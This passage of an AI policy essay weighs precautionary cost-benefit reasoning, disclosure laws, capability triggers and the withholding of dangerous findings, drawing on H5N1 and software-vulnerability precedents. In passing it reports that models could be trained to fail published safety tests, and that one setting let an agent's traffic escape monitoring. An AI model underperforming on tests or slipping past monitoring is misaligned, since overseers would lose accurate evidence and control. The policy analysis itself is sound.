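AI also differs from tobacco in a way that favours earlier action. Smokers can greatly reduce their own risk by quitting, as Bommasani and colleagues note, but people cannot opt out of an epidemic that somebody else starts.

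### How likely does the danger have to be?

This history doesn't show how probable a harm must be before a rule is worth its cost, but a simple calculation with invented numbers can help. Suppose a rule costs society 1 unit a year. If a certain capability of AI models is dangerous, it will do 30 units of harm a year, and the rule will prevent half of that. If the capability is harmless, the rule achieves nothing. If *p* is the probability that the capability is dangerous, the rule prevents an average of 15*p* units of harm a year, so it is worth having once *p* exceeds 1/15, or about 6.7%.

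If the probability of danger is 5%, the rule saves 0.75 units on average, a quarter of a unit less than it costs. At 10%, it saves 1.5 units, half a unit more than it costs. Even then, the capability is nine times as likely to be harmless as dangerous, so a legislator who insisted on proof would reject a rule worth having. But the severity of the harm doesn't justify the rule by itself, since the same harm isn't enough to justify it at 5%. Legislators probably can't determine from any existing test which of the two probabilities is right.

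The break-even point moves when the assumptions change, here one at a time:

| Illustrative assumption | Break-even probability | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6.7% | Loses | Pays |
| Harm is permanent and costs 60 | 3.3% | Pays | Pays |
| Legislature can't repeal the rule for five years | 26.3% | Loses | Loses |
| Rule prevents learning worth 0.5 | 10% | Loses | Breaks even |
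| Rule produces learning worth 0.5 | 3.3% | Pays | Pays |

*Irreversible harm* lowers the probability of harm at which a rule is justified. If people can't repair the damage, the losses continue, and if the total loss doubles from 30 to 60, that probability halves. *Metis AI* (2026) also summarises a 1974 result by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, being able to choose differently after learning more has value. A calculation that treats the decision as a single bet leaves this value out. Releasing an open-weight model is such a decision, so it warrants somewhat more caution than its expected harm suggests.

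A rule that legislators can't easily repeal is also an irreversible commitment, so the same reasoning counts against it. Suppose everyone will learn within a year whether the capability is dangerous. If the legislature can repeal the rule then, acting now risks only the first year's cost, and the break-even point stays at 6.7%. If the rule must stay for four more years, acting now wastes another 4 units when the capability proves harmless. The expected gain from acting now rather than waiting a year is 15*p* − 1 − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 5/19, or about 26%. A rule that expires unless legislators renew it is therefore much easier to justify than an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

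Learning by waiting is worth less if the information will arrive anyway. A legislature that has passed a repealable rule can read next year's studies as well as one that hasn't. Waiting produces more knowledge only when the rule would stop the learning. A ban on releasing a model, for example, would stop independent researchers from seeing how people use it. If that knowledge were worth half a unit, the rule would have to save 1.5 units to be worthwhile, and the break-even point would rise to 10%. But a rule that made developers test their models and report the results would produce knowledge. If that knowledge were also worth half a unit, the break-even point would fall to 3.3%. Casper and colleagues' distinction between substantive and process rules is largely between rules that prevent learning and rules that produce it.

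The case for waiting also depends on things staying roughly as they are in the meantime. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the economics of investment timing to a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. In its model, the winner keeps the prize, but everyone suffers if the technology causes a catastrophe. Each developer faces that loss whether it moves first or second, so the loss cancels out of the decision and a greater risk doesn't slow anyone down. This is a theoretical result, and real developers may be more careful than those in the model. Still, AI development continues while a legislature waits, and *p* may well be higher by the time the evidence is in.

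### Limits on a precautionary argument

Opponents can reply that almost any rule would clear a bar this low. If the harm is 30 million units instead of 30, the rule is worth adopting at any probability above one in 15 million. Nobody can estimate a probability that small or refute someone else's estimate, so whoever imagines the worst disaster wins the argument. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates for the risk from artificial general intelligence on the grounds that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". An opponent of the rule can also imagine a disaster, such as a plague that scientists could have stopped only with the help of an unrestricted model.

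This objection is right about some forms of the *precautionary principle*, the idea that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes a version that shifts the burden of proof to a technology's promoters, who must show that its benefits justify its spread. But the benefits of a general-purpose model are about as hard to prove in advance as its harms, so a legislature that applied this version literally could block nearly anything.

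*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) sets out a narrower version, based on a European Commission statement from 2000. Precaution applies if there is scientific uncertainty about a possible harm, the harm would be serious or irreversible, and doing nothing is riskier than taking proportionate measures. Most frightening stories about AI satisfy the first two conditions. The third is much harder to meet, because it requires evidence about the rule as well as the danger. If the rule in the example averted a tenth of the harm instead of half, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of the harm were above one in three. Someone who wants to restrict chatbots because of biological weapons therefore has to explain why an attacker wouldn't switch to an open model.

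The rule should also do better than lighter alternatives, not just inaction. A lighter rule might cost 0.2 units and avert 10 of the 30 units of harm. If the probability of harm is 10%, the lighter rule has an expected net benefit of 0.8 units, compared with 0.5 for the stricter rule. The stricter rule is better only above 16%, where its extra 5 units of protection outweigh its extra 0.8 units of cost. A legislator who compared the stricter rule only with inaction would adopt it at 7%.

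Dangers that nobody has thought of are harder to handle, but an argument from them can have limits too. According to *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), precaution makes sense when the safer option's advantage in unforeseen circumstances, multiplied by the weight given to those circumstances, exceeds what it loses in the foreseen ones. In the 5% case the rule falls short by a quarter of a unit, so a legislator who gives unforeseen circumstances a weight of 1% would have to believe that the rule saves at least 25 units in them. People can argue about whether that is plausible, which they can't do with a bare appeal to the unknown. They can also ask whether the rule might cause unforeseen harms of its own.

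Finally, the probability has to rest on something others can check, such as a description of how the capability could lead to harm, with test results for some of the steps. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) starts from the precautionary principle, but it treats weak evidence as a reason to gather more, through independent risk assessments and incident reports, rather than as a reason for a strict rule.

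## The case for laws that gather evidence and set triggers

A legislature that can't yet tell how dangerous a model is can still make the developer disclose what it knows. Some people therefore want lawmakers to start with rules that gather information and regulate conduct later. Bommasani and colleagues took this view in their 2025 report for California, which recommends "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules whose main purpose is to inform later decisions. Such a law can require developers to disclose their test results, report incidents and let outsiders test their models, and it can bar them from punishing whistleblowers. A law could go further and specify in advance what a developer must do if a test shows that its model has a particular ability.

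### What developers would have to report

The California report calls its approach "trust but verify": companies would publish information about their models, to standards that policymakers set, and others would check it. To make checking possible, the report favours legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. After release, developers would report harmful incidents, much as drug makers report side effects. Each measure can reveal something the others miss. Disclosure covers only what a company wrote down, and an outside test may show that the company got it wrong. Incident reports pick up harms nobody foresaw, and a whistleblower can describe a test the company decided not to run.

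*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* applies the same idea in 15 goals for regulation. One is to set up a government institute that studies AI risks and tests systems. Nine would require developers to document their models and practices. Developers would register their frontier models, including any they never release, and record what each is for, how they and independent assessors judged its risks, and what they plan to do about those risks. They would also record how people use the models, how well they guard against theft, how much computing power they have and how they would shut a model down. Two more goals are meant to keep developers honest in these documents. Officials would see full versions and the public would see redacted ones, and courts could compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. The last three goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers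 and require incident reporting.

Casper and colleagues marked seven jurisdictions against the list in February 2025. Their marks add up as follows:

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 (one only proposed) | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil (all in a bill, not yet law) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2 (both only proposed) | 12 |
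| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

These totals don't measure whether the policies worked, and they count a rule on labelling AI images the same as one on risk assessment. They also predate US states' frontier AI laws. The gaps shared by every jurisdiction are more informative. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare developers' records.

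Exactly which developers a law covers also matters less when the law requires reporting than when it bans products. A badly drawn ban may stop a harmless product, while a badly drawn registration rule makes some company fill in unnecessary forms, a burden Casper and colleagues consider negligible beside the risks.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divides the information developers would report into three kinds and proposes who should receive each. Details of how a developer builds and deploys its models would go only to government, because competitors could exploit them. Findings about risks and harms, and descriptions of safeguards, would go to government, independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own, which gives companies a reason to report even where no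 law requires it.

In biology, this would mean giving government a list of the biological data used in training. A wider group would see the results of dangerous capability evaluations, especially evidence of marginal risk, which legislators most lack. Developers would also report near misses, which databases of actual AI harms leave out. The proposal would not share this information with the public, but Casper and colleagues want the public to see at least a redacted version. Some of the ten people behind the proposal worked at Google DeepMind, which may partly explain its attention to trade secrets and reputation.

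### From a test result to a duty

Companies made conditional promises about AI safety before legislatures considered laws of the same kind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied levels of model ability to levels of safeguards, and OpenAI published its own version that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment later that year, called such promises "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections in place. Like the blueprint in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, such commitments might let people who disagree about the danger agree on a response.

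A company can rewrite its own promise, though, but not an if-then law. Such a law would need someone to define its trigger precisely enough for a court to apply.

In a hypothetical example, a statute covers models that help untrained people with a task standing in for part of the work of making a pathogen. If a model raises their success rate by 20 percentage points over the internet alone, the developer must tell the regulator within 72 hours and may not release the model until an outside tester confirms that safeguards have cut the gain to below five points. The developer recruits 200 people and gives half of them the model with its safeguards off. Thirty of the 100 people with the model succeed, compared with ten of the 100 using only the internet.

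The measured gain is exactly 20 points. But with groups of this size, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 31 points, so the developer's duty depends on how legislators worded the trigger:

| The duty applies if | Gain needed in this trial | Result at 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| The trial shows with 95% confidence that the gain exceeds 20 points | About 32 points | No duty |
| The best estimate is at least 20 points | 20 points | Duty, barely |
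| The trial cannot rule out a gain of 20 points | About 11 points | Duty |

All three rules set the threshold at 20, but the strictest takes effect at about a third of the gain needed to trigger the most lenient. If legislators debate only that number, whoever drafts the rule's wording will make much of the decision.

The closest thing to a trigger in recent American proposals is in a confidential draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress and Politico obtained in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it to the department. The government could then block a model only if it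 posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

This trigger is based on expected harm. The trial in the invented example wouldn't satisfy it, because a 20-point gain on a substitute task doesn't show that an attack is imminent. An evaluator would also have to assess who might use the model, whether they could get the materials and whether the safeguards would hold. If evaluators take "imminent" literally, the government could wait for nearly the kind of proof that triggers are supposed to make unnecessary.

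Safety advocates criticized the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

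### New York and Illinois

State legislatures have so far concentrated on requiring developers to disclose evidence. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that the act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report such incidents.

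Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in 2026, and most of it takes effect on the same day as New York's law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical in definitions, requirements and enforcement. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for a de facto national standard. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, update it every year, and report on each new or substantially modified model before deploying it. The framework must cover the risks of models used only internally, which matters because outsiders have no other way to learn about those risks.

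Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in January 2028. The California and New York laws have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The 72-hour report and the annual audit give legislators different evidence about dangerous capabilities. An incident report is fast, but it arrives only after something has gone wrong and the developer has noticed. An audit takes place even in a year without incidents. But it examines the developer's compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), so it is better evidence about the company's conduct than about what its model can do. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass while knowing little about its model. The audit may also describe a model that the company has already replaced.

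Both laws largely let the company decide how to respond to an alarming test result. But once a company promises in its framework to strengthen safeguards at some threshold, the Illinois auditor can check whether it kept the promise. This gives a voluntary if-then commitment some legal weight, although the company still chooses both the threshold and the response. The penalties are modest. Latham & Watkins put the Illinois maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just exceeds the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, which is probably less than it would lose by postponing an important release.

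### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines federal legislation that would go considerably further than the state laws. It would be built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises what the CEO's five principles would require. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. If the risk to the public were unacceptable, the government could block a model's release or stop the company from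 training it or using it internally. Evaluators would work within each company with roughly the access of an employee. Companies would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days.

The power to stop training is the boldest part. SB 1047 would have required developers to follow their own safety protocols, and Anthropic's October draft concerned the release or use of finished models. A government that can stop training could act before a dangerous model exists, but it would have to rely on predictions if it acted before training started, because there would be no model to test. It could also test partly trained versions, though a model may gain abilities later.

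Amodei has also replaced a precise trigger with a vague one. "Unacceptable risk" would cover cases that fall short of the October draft's $1 billion threshold, but developers couldn't tell in advance which result would stop their work. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process would help with how officials decide, but it wouldn't define how much risk is unacceptable.

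The outline would leave states more authority than the October draft, which would have overridden some of their AI laws. Amodei says a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models businesses now use.

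Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If evaluators and audits cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and half of revenue for one earning $10 million. Whether a small company bears those costs depends on whom the law covers. The New York and Illinois laws impose their heaviest duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million, so the smaller company would escape them. Sacks himself wrote that some ideas in the October draft "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). His complaint then was that the draft's threshold of 10^25 training operations, a tenth of SB 53's, would eventually catch startups.

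Raising the threshold would address much of Sacks's objection but strengthen Newsom's earlier one, because a small specialised model may also be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter. A legislature could ask small developers for a short report and reserve embedded evaluators for the largest. That Anthropic might profit from the rules is a reason to examine their scope closely, but it isn't evidence that the rules would fail to reduce risk. It also doesn't explain why a company would want the government to have the power to halt that company's training.

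None of this is close to becoming law. VandeHei and Allen found no new legislation 11 weeks after Amodei first called for oversight in September. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed.

### Disclosure in place of protection

Publishing a dangerous finding doesn't stop anyone from releasing the model. Legislators who pass a disclosure law may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and companies can point to the law when someone proposes a stricter one. Cigarette makers benefited from a mild warning on the packet. Hashim feared that Anthropic's October bill would likewise use up a rare political opportunity. In June 2026, Amodei conceded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and similar measures were insufficient,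 though they had seemed to be all that was possible.

Industry sometimes worries that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that if disclosed facts persuade lawmakers to do more, then evidence-based policy is working as it should. This is a good answer, but it assumes that lawmakers will read the reports and act in time. A finding can arrive in the week of a release, when the legislature may not be in session.

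Someone needs the power to act on the information these laws gather. Bommasani and colleagues note that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that incident reports uncover, without new powers specific to AI. That would work better for a faulty medical chatbot than for a model that helps with pathogens, because no existing agency clearly controls such models.

Legislators could also impose a general duty at once. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with broad principles, such as that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", and having regulators and third parties closely watch how developers comply. Governments would meanwhile build up regulators' expertise, and the approach would probably come to rely more on specific rules, though how much could vary by requirement. The proposal assumes that regulators can judge a company's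 practices before they know enough to prescribe better ones, and that frontier developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. Both assumptions seem reasonable for companies of this size. But a regulator enforcing a vague duty has a lot of discretion, and people who want strong evidence before strict rules would rightly ask what evidence limits that discretion.

### Triggers without good tests

An if-then rule needs a reliable test of whether its condition has been met. Kolt and colleagues observe that lawmakers can tie a reporting duty to a date, such as a set number of days before release, or to a capability threshold, which may be harder to define. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found many benchmarks meant to measure the harmlessness of AI systems mostly tracked how capable a model was in general. A trigger based on such a benchmark would apply to every strong model, including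 those that aren't dangerous.

Even a good test becomes less useful over time. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules go out of date quickly and that they encourage box-ticking by companies. If a statute named one laboratory task, developers could train their models to do badly at that task while leaving related abilities intact.

Writing a trigger into law is manageable for some dangers but a serious problem for others. Researchers already know how to run human uplift studies in biology, so a legislature could specify the question and the size of gain that matters, and let an agency choose and update the task. Nobody has an equally convincing experiment for whether a model would escape its developer's control. For that danger, a legislature would do better to attach duties to something it can observe, such as the start of a large training run, and require a risk assessment at that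 point, as Amodei's outline does.

### Would developers stop looking?

A company that doesn't run a test has no bad result to disclose. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a legal duty to report safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A trigger strengthens that deterrent, because a bad result then delays the company's release as well as embarrassing it.

A law could require the test itself, but a company could still run a weak one. In the invented example, suppose the developer recruits 20 people for each group instead of 100. If the duty applies only once the trial shows with 95% confidence that the gain exceeds 20 points, a small trial helps the developer. With two successes in the internet group, 12 of the 20 people with the model would have to succeed to trigger the duty, which is a gain of 50 points. If the duty instead applies whenever the trial can't rule out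 a gain of 20 points, three successes with the model against two in the internet group would trigger it, so a small trial hurts the developer. A company that believes its model is safe would then have a strong incentive to pay for a large, careful study. Good studies take time, however, and waiting for them would delay some harmless models.

Outside evaluators help too, if they don't depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic's October draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. But an evaluator who hopes for next year's contract may still be lenient. A regulator that assigned evaluators to companies and charged the companies for them would remove most of that incentive.

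Lawsuits are harder to deal with because the proposals conflict. Kolt and colleagues would give developers a safe harbour, so that taking part in the reporting scheme didn't expose them to liability. Casper and colleagues want courts to use developers' documents more. They cite the case over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, in which a California court upheld an award against Ford in 1981, as an example of internal records about a danger helping to defeat a company. Amodei opposes any weakening of liability. A narrow safe harbour could reconcile some of these views. A plaintiff couldn't use the act of reporting a finding against the company, but could still sue over what the company did after it knew.

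## The case for keeping dangerous findings inside government

Some people think the law should make developers report dangerous findings to officials but not to the public. Suppose a company discovers that its model greatly helps untrained people with a step towards a biological weapon. Officials could check the finding, demand better safeguards and warn the firms that sell DNA, without an announcement that attackers would also read. Kolt and colleagues proposed a reporting scheme that leaves out the public. In June 2026 the US government reportedly told its AI testing centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026).

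Officials may also understand a finding better than the public could. As Bengio notes, key evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face is confidential. A developer may know that its model can solve a laboratory problem, while an intelligence agency knows that a hostile group is stuck on it. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a similar gap in biology. Researchers created a strain of mousepox that killed normally resistant mice, and the same technique might have made smallpox more virulent. Neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to the classified information that would have helped them judge the danger.

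### What attackers can learn

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an *information hazard* as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. Demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible, for instance, can make others more likely to succeed in building one. An *attention hazard* arises when a publication singles out the most promising of the many methods available to attackers, which saves them a lot of searching even if every method was already public.

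A capability finding usually gives people a dangerous idea without the technical details needed to carry it out. If a developer announces that its model can troubleshoot virology experiments better than most experts, nobody learns how to make a virus. But someone who had given up on a failing experiment learns that the model is worth asking, and a report on which steps the model does best would show them where to start.

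This argument is strongest when the finding is surprising. OpenAI publicly warned in 2025 about AI helping novices, so attackers would learn little from another such warning. They would learn much more from a finding that AI had made some neglected kind of attack practical.

Secrecy can also reveal information. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. If a regulator published biology results for nine models and withheld them for the tenth, readers would guess why. The regulator would do better to decide what to publish before seeing any results.

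### Tests, candour and competition

Once a test is public, developers can train their models on it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. It notes that companies have sometimes tried several variants of a model to score well on particular benchmarks of general ability, and that similar problems might arise in safety testing, where companies would be tempted to aim for low scores.

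Suppose a regulator publishes a random 100 of its 200 test questions and keeps the rest secret. If a model answers 70% of the secret questions correctly but only 35% of the published ones, the gap is far too large to be chance, and the developer has probably trained the model to fail the published questions. If the regulator had published all 200, it would have seen only the reassuring 35%. This is a good reason to keep some questions secret, but it doesn't justify withholding the model's score on them.

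Companies may also be franker in private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for embedded evaluators, as Amodei's outline does. Staff may informally tell these evaluators things they haven't raised with management. In a trial at Anthropic, the evaluation group METR found that changing a single setting made the company's software misclassify traffic from its own AI agents, so monitoring was much less likely to cover that traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. But METR later described the flaw in public, so evaluators with confidential access can still publish conclusions.

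Fear of lawsuits can make companies write less down, and it is harder to overcome. An informal promise of confidentiality might not reassure them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a case in which a federal court made Capital One, a US bank, hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, as did participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

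Detailed reports might also help competitors, so Kolt and colleagues would send details of how developers build their models only to government. Rivals could receive some other reports with the developer's name removed, though trusted officials would still see it. These are reasonable ways to protect trade secrets, but that concern gives little reason to hide the result itself, because rivals can test a model once it is on sale.

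### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The teams had made it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people.

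US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose members have security clearance, what to do. In December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals publish the papers without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted the idea hazard and tried to prevent the data hazard. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that Fouchier had already announced the result at a conference, so the board could hardly have contained the idea. The board's chair said the board did not mean to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them.

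The journals agreed, although no law required them to. *Science* did so on the condition that the government write a plan for giving the details to responsible scientists who asked. But board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that the board found no good international mechanism for doing this and that no agency was willing to take it on. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

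The board reconsidered in March after receiving revised manuscripts and new information. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines, and that redaction could damage international cooperation on pandemics.

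The six dissenters read the same Fouchier manuscript and concluded that it was "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that anyone would soon be able to use the mutations for surveillance. Eighteen people with security clearance and the full text couldn't agree on whether the manuscript was dangerous. An official deciding whether to withhold an AI finding will often face the same difficulty, with evidence that is less well understood.

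Nobody had set a date or a condition for ending the secrecy. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over publication. The US health secretary accepted the board's new advice in April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2. The details might have stayed restricted much longer if the plan for sharing them had worked.

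Later US policies moved the main decision to before the government funds such an experiment. By the time a manuscript exists, its authors have usually shared the findings with colleagues, which makes it difficult to control who else sees them. Those policies cover only government-funded research, so a similar policy for AI would miss most developers' tests. But a developer and a regulator could still agree, before a test begins, on who will see the results.

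### Software flaws and a fixed deadline

Computer security has a more settled practice called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the public learns of it later. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University acts as a go-between. In October 2000 it announced that it would publish flaws within 45 days, whether or not a fix was ready (Menke, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, 2000).

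CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still calls for publishing a flaw 45 days after it is first reported. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires something difficult, such as changing a technical standard. Before publication, it tells the affected companies and trusted people who can help, sometimes including operators of critical infrastructure at risk. If a company disputes the finding, CERT/CC also publishes the company's statement.

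The private period protects users from attackers who would otherwise learn of the flaw before a fix existed, and the deadline protects them if the company would otherwise leave it unfixed. CERT/CC doesn't wait indefinitely because, in its experience, people who find flaws and see no responsible route to disclosure often publish them to force the company to act. It negotiates dates with companies but makes the final decision itself, so a company can't keep a flaw secret by failing to fix it.

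A trick that gets a chatbot past its safeguards is similar to a software flaw. Once the developer has blocked the trick, publishing it is much less dangerous. A finding that a model can help make a pathogen is closer to the H5N1 case. The model's developer may be able to add safeguards if the model runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model, and the real fix may be better DNA screening or a new vaccine, which could take years. A 45-day limit would be too short for some of these findings, but somebody would still have to justify each extension under a longer limit.

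### Four levels of disclosure

Publishing a finding can mean very different things. The examples in the table come from the invented trial described earlier, which compared people using a model with people using only the internet.

| Level | Example | What publication risks | What a legislator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached | The model has reached the developer's biology threshold | Draws attackers' attention to the model | That the developer thinks stronger safeguards are due |
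| Summary result | The model raised the success rate from 10% to 30% | May show attackers which step has become easier | How much the model adds to existing tools |
| Test method | Who took part, what the task stood for, whether safeguards were on | Developers may train against the test; some techniques may help attackers | Whether the result deserves belief |
| Hazardous detail | Dangerous questions, correct answers, laboratory steps | Gives attackers usable instructions | Almost nothing more |

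The test method is the hardest level to handle because only part of it is harmless. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model, rather than only testing for them, could be sensitive to share. Other details of the method, such as the number of participants, are hardly sensitive. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) likewise separates openness about evidence from openness about capability, and recommends that researchers record why they redacted something.

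McCaslin and colleagues show how much a developer can safely publish. Their standard has 28 criteria, such as reporting how many questions the test had, which safeguards were active and what score would suggest that the model lacks the ability. They redact the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps from one sample question, but a reader can still see that it asks for a long and difficult procedure. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer gives it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which adds a statement to the system card.

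Developers already withhold some tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a model under Meta's safety framework, lists a category of private tests for work that corresponds directly to making harmful biological agents. Readers can't repeat these tests, so the credibility of the results depends on who checked them.

Someone also has to check that the secrecy is necessary. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a major AI conference use a confidential panel to decide whether withheld material is sensitive. If a claim were too sensitive even for the panel, researchers could mention it as background but couldn't use it as a paper's main evidence. Legislators could adopt a similar rule and refuse to base a strict law mainly on a finding that no independent reviewer may examine.

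### What a legislator needs to see

To justify a strict rule on biological weapons, a legislator needs the summary result, including the comparison with existing tools, and enough of the method to judge whether to trust the result. A gain of 20 points among ten volunteers, for example, is weak evidence. The legislator doesn't need the hazardous detail, because someone who knows that chatbots help novices past a difficult step can vote for DNA screening without knowing how the step is done. An announcement that a model has reached a threshold may be enough for a lighter rule, such as a duty to commission an outside test.

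There is a very good case for keeping hazardous detail inside government, and a good case for keeping some test methods there. The case for withholding summary results is much weaker. Summaries can carry an idea hazard, but officials could usually reduce it by describing the dangerous step in general terms. Publishing a summary also lets independent experts dispute it before a legislature relies on it.

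A finding kept inside government may still not reach the legislature. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers might share dangerous capabilities with only some government bodies, which should be able to protect the information, understand it, act on it and remain impartial. An agency could meet all four conditions without telling legislators anything. SB 53 already requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes publishing summaries and sharing confidential detail with trusted outsiders or regulators, such as that office or the EU AI Office. A law could give a legislative committee the right to a closed briefing on findings too sensitive even to summarise in public.

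The law should also specify when secrecy ends. It could require officials to publish a summary of the findings after a fixed period, unless a body that neither built nor tested the model gave written reasons for an extension. Hazardous details could stay secret for as long as they remained dangerous.

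## Whether published test results shaped California's SB 53

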